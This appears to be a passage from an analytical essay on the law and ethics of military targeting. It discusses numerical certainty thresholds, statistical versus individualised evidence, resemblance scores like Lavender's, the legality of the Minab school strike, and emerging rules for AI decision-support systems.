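The best argument for a numerical threshold starts from Cox and Corn's complaint that two officers can both call themselves reasonably certain when one means 60 per cent and the other 95. Lawyers could teach a number, and investigators could check decisions against it. Software strengthens the case because someone already has to choose the score at which it flags a person. With a published minimum, operations staff who were short of targets could not set that score any lower.

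Schmitt and Schauss make the best argument against a fixed numerical threshold, which is that the right level of certainty depends on the situation. A threshold of 95 per cent could forbid a soldier to shoot a man who is probably about to shoot him, yet permit an attack on a sleeping man even when waiting a day would establish who he is. People are also bad at estimating such probabilities. A strike cell that treats six ambiguous observations as independent can convince itself that it has met almost any threshold.

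A numerical threshold would work better for a list than for an individual decision. An armed force can investigate a random sample of the names, estimate the list's precision and refuse to use the list if the estimate is below the threshold. Meeting the threshold would not authorise an attack on anyone named, since officers would still have to verify each person, but the requirement would at least keep them from starting with an unreliable list.

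### Ninety fighters among 100 men

Suppose an army knows that 90 of the 100 men in a building are fighters, but knows nothing else about any of them. A man walks out alone, and a sniper has him in view. The probability that he is a fighter is 90 per cent.

If the building is a military position, the legal question in bombing it is whether the expected deaths of the ten civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The sniper faces a different question, because he is aiming at one man and has to decide whether that man is a lawful target. If he shoots everyone who comes out, on the same evidence each time, he knows he will kill ten civilians.

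Now suppose the army knows nothing about the building, but a lookout reports seeing this man fire at its troops. Allowing for the chance that the lookout is wrong, the probability is again 90 per cent. Many people would find the shot easier to justify in this case, although the probability is the same.

Philosophers have discussed this puzzle mostly in connection with courts. In *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a taxi that causes an accident at night in a town where one company runs six of the ten cabs. That company is probably responsible, but Thomson thought a court should not hold it liable on the ratio alone. She wanted individualised evidence, meaning evidence with a suitable causal connection to the fact in dispute. If the lookout is right, he made his report because the man fired. The count of 90 fighters has no such connection to what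 this man did and would apply equally to whoever came through the door.

David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the conclusion been false. The lookout would probably not have reported the man if the man had not fired, but the army would have the same figure of 90 in 100 even if the man were one of the ten civilians.

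They argued that courts should care about this because of incentives. If a court punishes people for belonging to a group with a high crime rate, obeying the law does little to keep a member out of prison. The point about incentives applies well to attacks too, although courts punish past acts and an attack is supposed to prevent future ones. A lorry driver who refuses to carry messages for an armed group gains little safety if his ordinary route makes him a target.

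In *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War* (2015), Seth Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was that the person was innocent. That principle alone does not distinguish the lookout's report from the headcount if both really give 90 per cent. But it counts against lowering a threshold to fill a day's target list, because the people added are more likely to be innocent, which also makes it worse to kill those who are.

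Others reply that all evidence is statistical. Frederick Schauer defends a view of this kind in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A lookout's report is worth believing only because such reports are usually true, which is itself a statistical fact. If an army shoots 100 men on separate reports that are each 90 per cent reliable, it should expect to kill about ten innocent men, just as it would by relying on the headcount.

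That reply is correct about the expected number of deaths, but officers can check the two kinds of evidence in different ways. They can test the lookout's report by asking how far away the lookout was, how good the light was and whether anyone else saw the man fire. More work on the headcount can make it more accurate, but officers would still have to observe the man at the door to learn about him.

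The duty to verify makes the philosophical dispute less urgent to settle. If the sniper can safely wait to see whether the man picks up a weapon, waiting is feasible and Article 57 requires it. But there may be no time for a further check if the man is running towards a patrol with something in his hands. Being 90 per cent sure could therefore be enough in the second case but not in the first.

### What this means for a resemblance score

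A score like Lavender's, which rates people by their resemblance to known militants, falls somewhere between the headcount and the lookout's report. Under Thomson's test, its place between them depends largely on the features used to calculate it. If a fighter keeps changing phones to avoid surveillance, his membership caused that evidence. Living in a district with many fighters is more like being one of the 100 men in the building. If both features raise the score, an officer who sees only the total cannot tell how much each contributed.

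Sensitivity is a harder test. A classifier may pass it for the population as a whole but fail it for the civilians it is most likely to flag. Most people in a large population would probably score low if they were not members, but someone who lives or works among fighters might not. The phone records of Ahmad Zaidan, the reporter whom SKYNET ranked highly, could have looked the same whether or not he belonged to al-Qaeda.

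Schauer's view would allow a score to count as much as any other evidence of equal strength. To judge that strength, an officer would need to know what share of people with that score are fighters under present conditions. The officer cannot get that figure from the average precision of a whole list, measured months earlier.

People with high scores also may not fit the legal category of people who may be attacked. The Reiss Center on Law and Security notes that armed groups do not give their members a formal legal status as a state's army does, so governments have to look at other factors, such as the functions people perform. The Red Cross says members may be attacked at any time only if they have a continuous combat function. Schmitt and Schauss, like the US manual, hold that any member may be attacked, except medical and religious staff. A score that correctly identified a group's bookkeeper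 would therefore be enough to show that he may be attacked on the American view, but not on the Red Cross's.

A lawful target may still be someone a soldier should spare. Wood and Rebera argue that software can correctly identify an enemy combatant and still miss morally important reasons not to attack, because nobody can train it on every factor that might be relevant.

### Was the Minab strike unlawful?

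An attack can be unlawful without being a war crime, and planners can breach their duty of precaution without meaning to hit a civilian. Legal analyses of the strike on the school in Minab therefore treat these issues separately.

The school was a civilian building. If US forces attacked it, Boothby concludes, they appear to have breached the bans on attacking civilians and civilian objects. Just Security's analysis reaches the same result on the apparent facts, because a target must actually be military. But it notes that the United States considers it sufficient to believe, reasonably and in good faith, that the target is military. Under that approach, the attack's lawfulness depends on whether the belief was reasonable, which depends on what the planners had checked.

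There is a strong case that the attacker failed to take adequate precautions. The building could not move, and Boothby points out that the long military build-up before the war gave planners time to choose the first day's targets with great care. Journalists later identified the school from open sources, so Gbele thinks the military could feasibly have done the same. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) also argues that a violation is likely, assuming that nobody sought visual confirmation and that staff relied on flawed AI output. The argument does not need the assumption about AI, because the military had to check an outdated database entry regardless of whether a person or a program retrieved it.

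The individual analysts may have a defence. Investigators must judge people by the information available to them at the time, and under the US manual a mistake that kills civilians is not in itself a breach of the duty. An analyst with an hour for each target could not repair a neglected database. Senior commanders could have ordered the repair years earlier, and Kumar cites the argument that the duty to gather information can extend to the highest levels of command.

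Just Security also raises an issue about the three missiles that it says hit the site in succession. If anyone could have seen the result of the first in time to stop the others, the duty of constant care required a reassessment.

Iran also had a duty to protect civilians under its control, and Boothby regards placing the school so close to a military compound as a clear breach of it. Even if it was, that would not excuse the attackers, because under Article 51 of the protocol one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the duty to take precautions.

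A war crime also requires a guilty mind, and lawyers disagree about which mental states qualify. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, though the United States is not a party to it. According to Just Security, an error caused by an old database entry falls well short of that standard.

Kumar argues that recklessness can be enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal took that view in the Galić case, and so does the Red Cross. *Education under attack during conflict* (Irish Centre for Human Rights, 2026) also notes that recklessness has been considered an appropriate standard. In April 2026, more than 100 US-based experts, including Schmitt, said that the strike probably violated the law and could be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless. The US military, however, generally takes "willfully" to mean deliberately,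 which would exclude recklessness.

These analyses appeared before CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about badly outdated intelligence. If that is true, it strengthens the case for recklessness, which involves knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. But Just Security had written that command responsibility was unlikely without evidence of a specific warning about the misclassification, and a general warning about a database is weaker evidence.

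A charge of dereliction of duty under US military law may be more realistic, because it does not require intent to hit a school. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and negligently failed to perform it. That could be difficult when an error passed through several offices over nearly a decade.

Past practice suggests that serious punishment is unlikely. After US forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. It concluded that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional, and Kumar describes the disciplinary measures as minimal.

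### Rules for software that advises

No treaty sets a minimum accuracy for decision-support systems, but the general duties still apply to the people who use them. Gbele argues that if software shapes what a commander sees, the duty to verify must include checking the software's reliability as well as the target. Having a person approve the attack does not satisfy the duty if that person sees only what an unreliable program has selected.

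The more specific rules and proposals mostly concern weapons. US Directive 3000.09 does not cover a program that only gives an officer a list of names. The review the White House ordered in 2026 would change this only if the Pentagon widened the directive's scope.

The Red Cross called in 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. It has also asked that people keep control and judgement when they use AI for tasks with serious consequences for human life, which would include choosing targets. These positions influence governments but are not legally binding.

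UN talks in Geneva have a mandate to work out elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons by the end of 2026. They proceed by consensus, so a few objectors can block a result. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly opened a broader discussion of military AI that can include decision-support systems. As of early December 2026, no treaty specific to such systems was in force.

Oliverio reported that the US congressional hearing of September 2026 addressed decisions that people approve with the help of AI, but a hearing does not create a rule. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still proposing what legislators should ask the Defense Department about AI targeting and its safeguards for civilians.

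The law may become stricter in practice without a new treaty. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes the wide discretion that the "reasonable commander" standard leaves, and argues that AI use is changing the law of targeting. Which precautions are feasible depends partly on the tools available. Once a headquarters can check every planned target against a current map of schools in a few seconds, a commander who skips the check will struggle to argue that it was not feasible.
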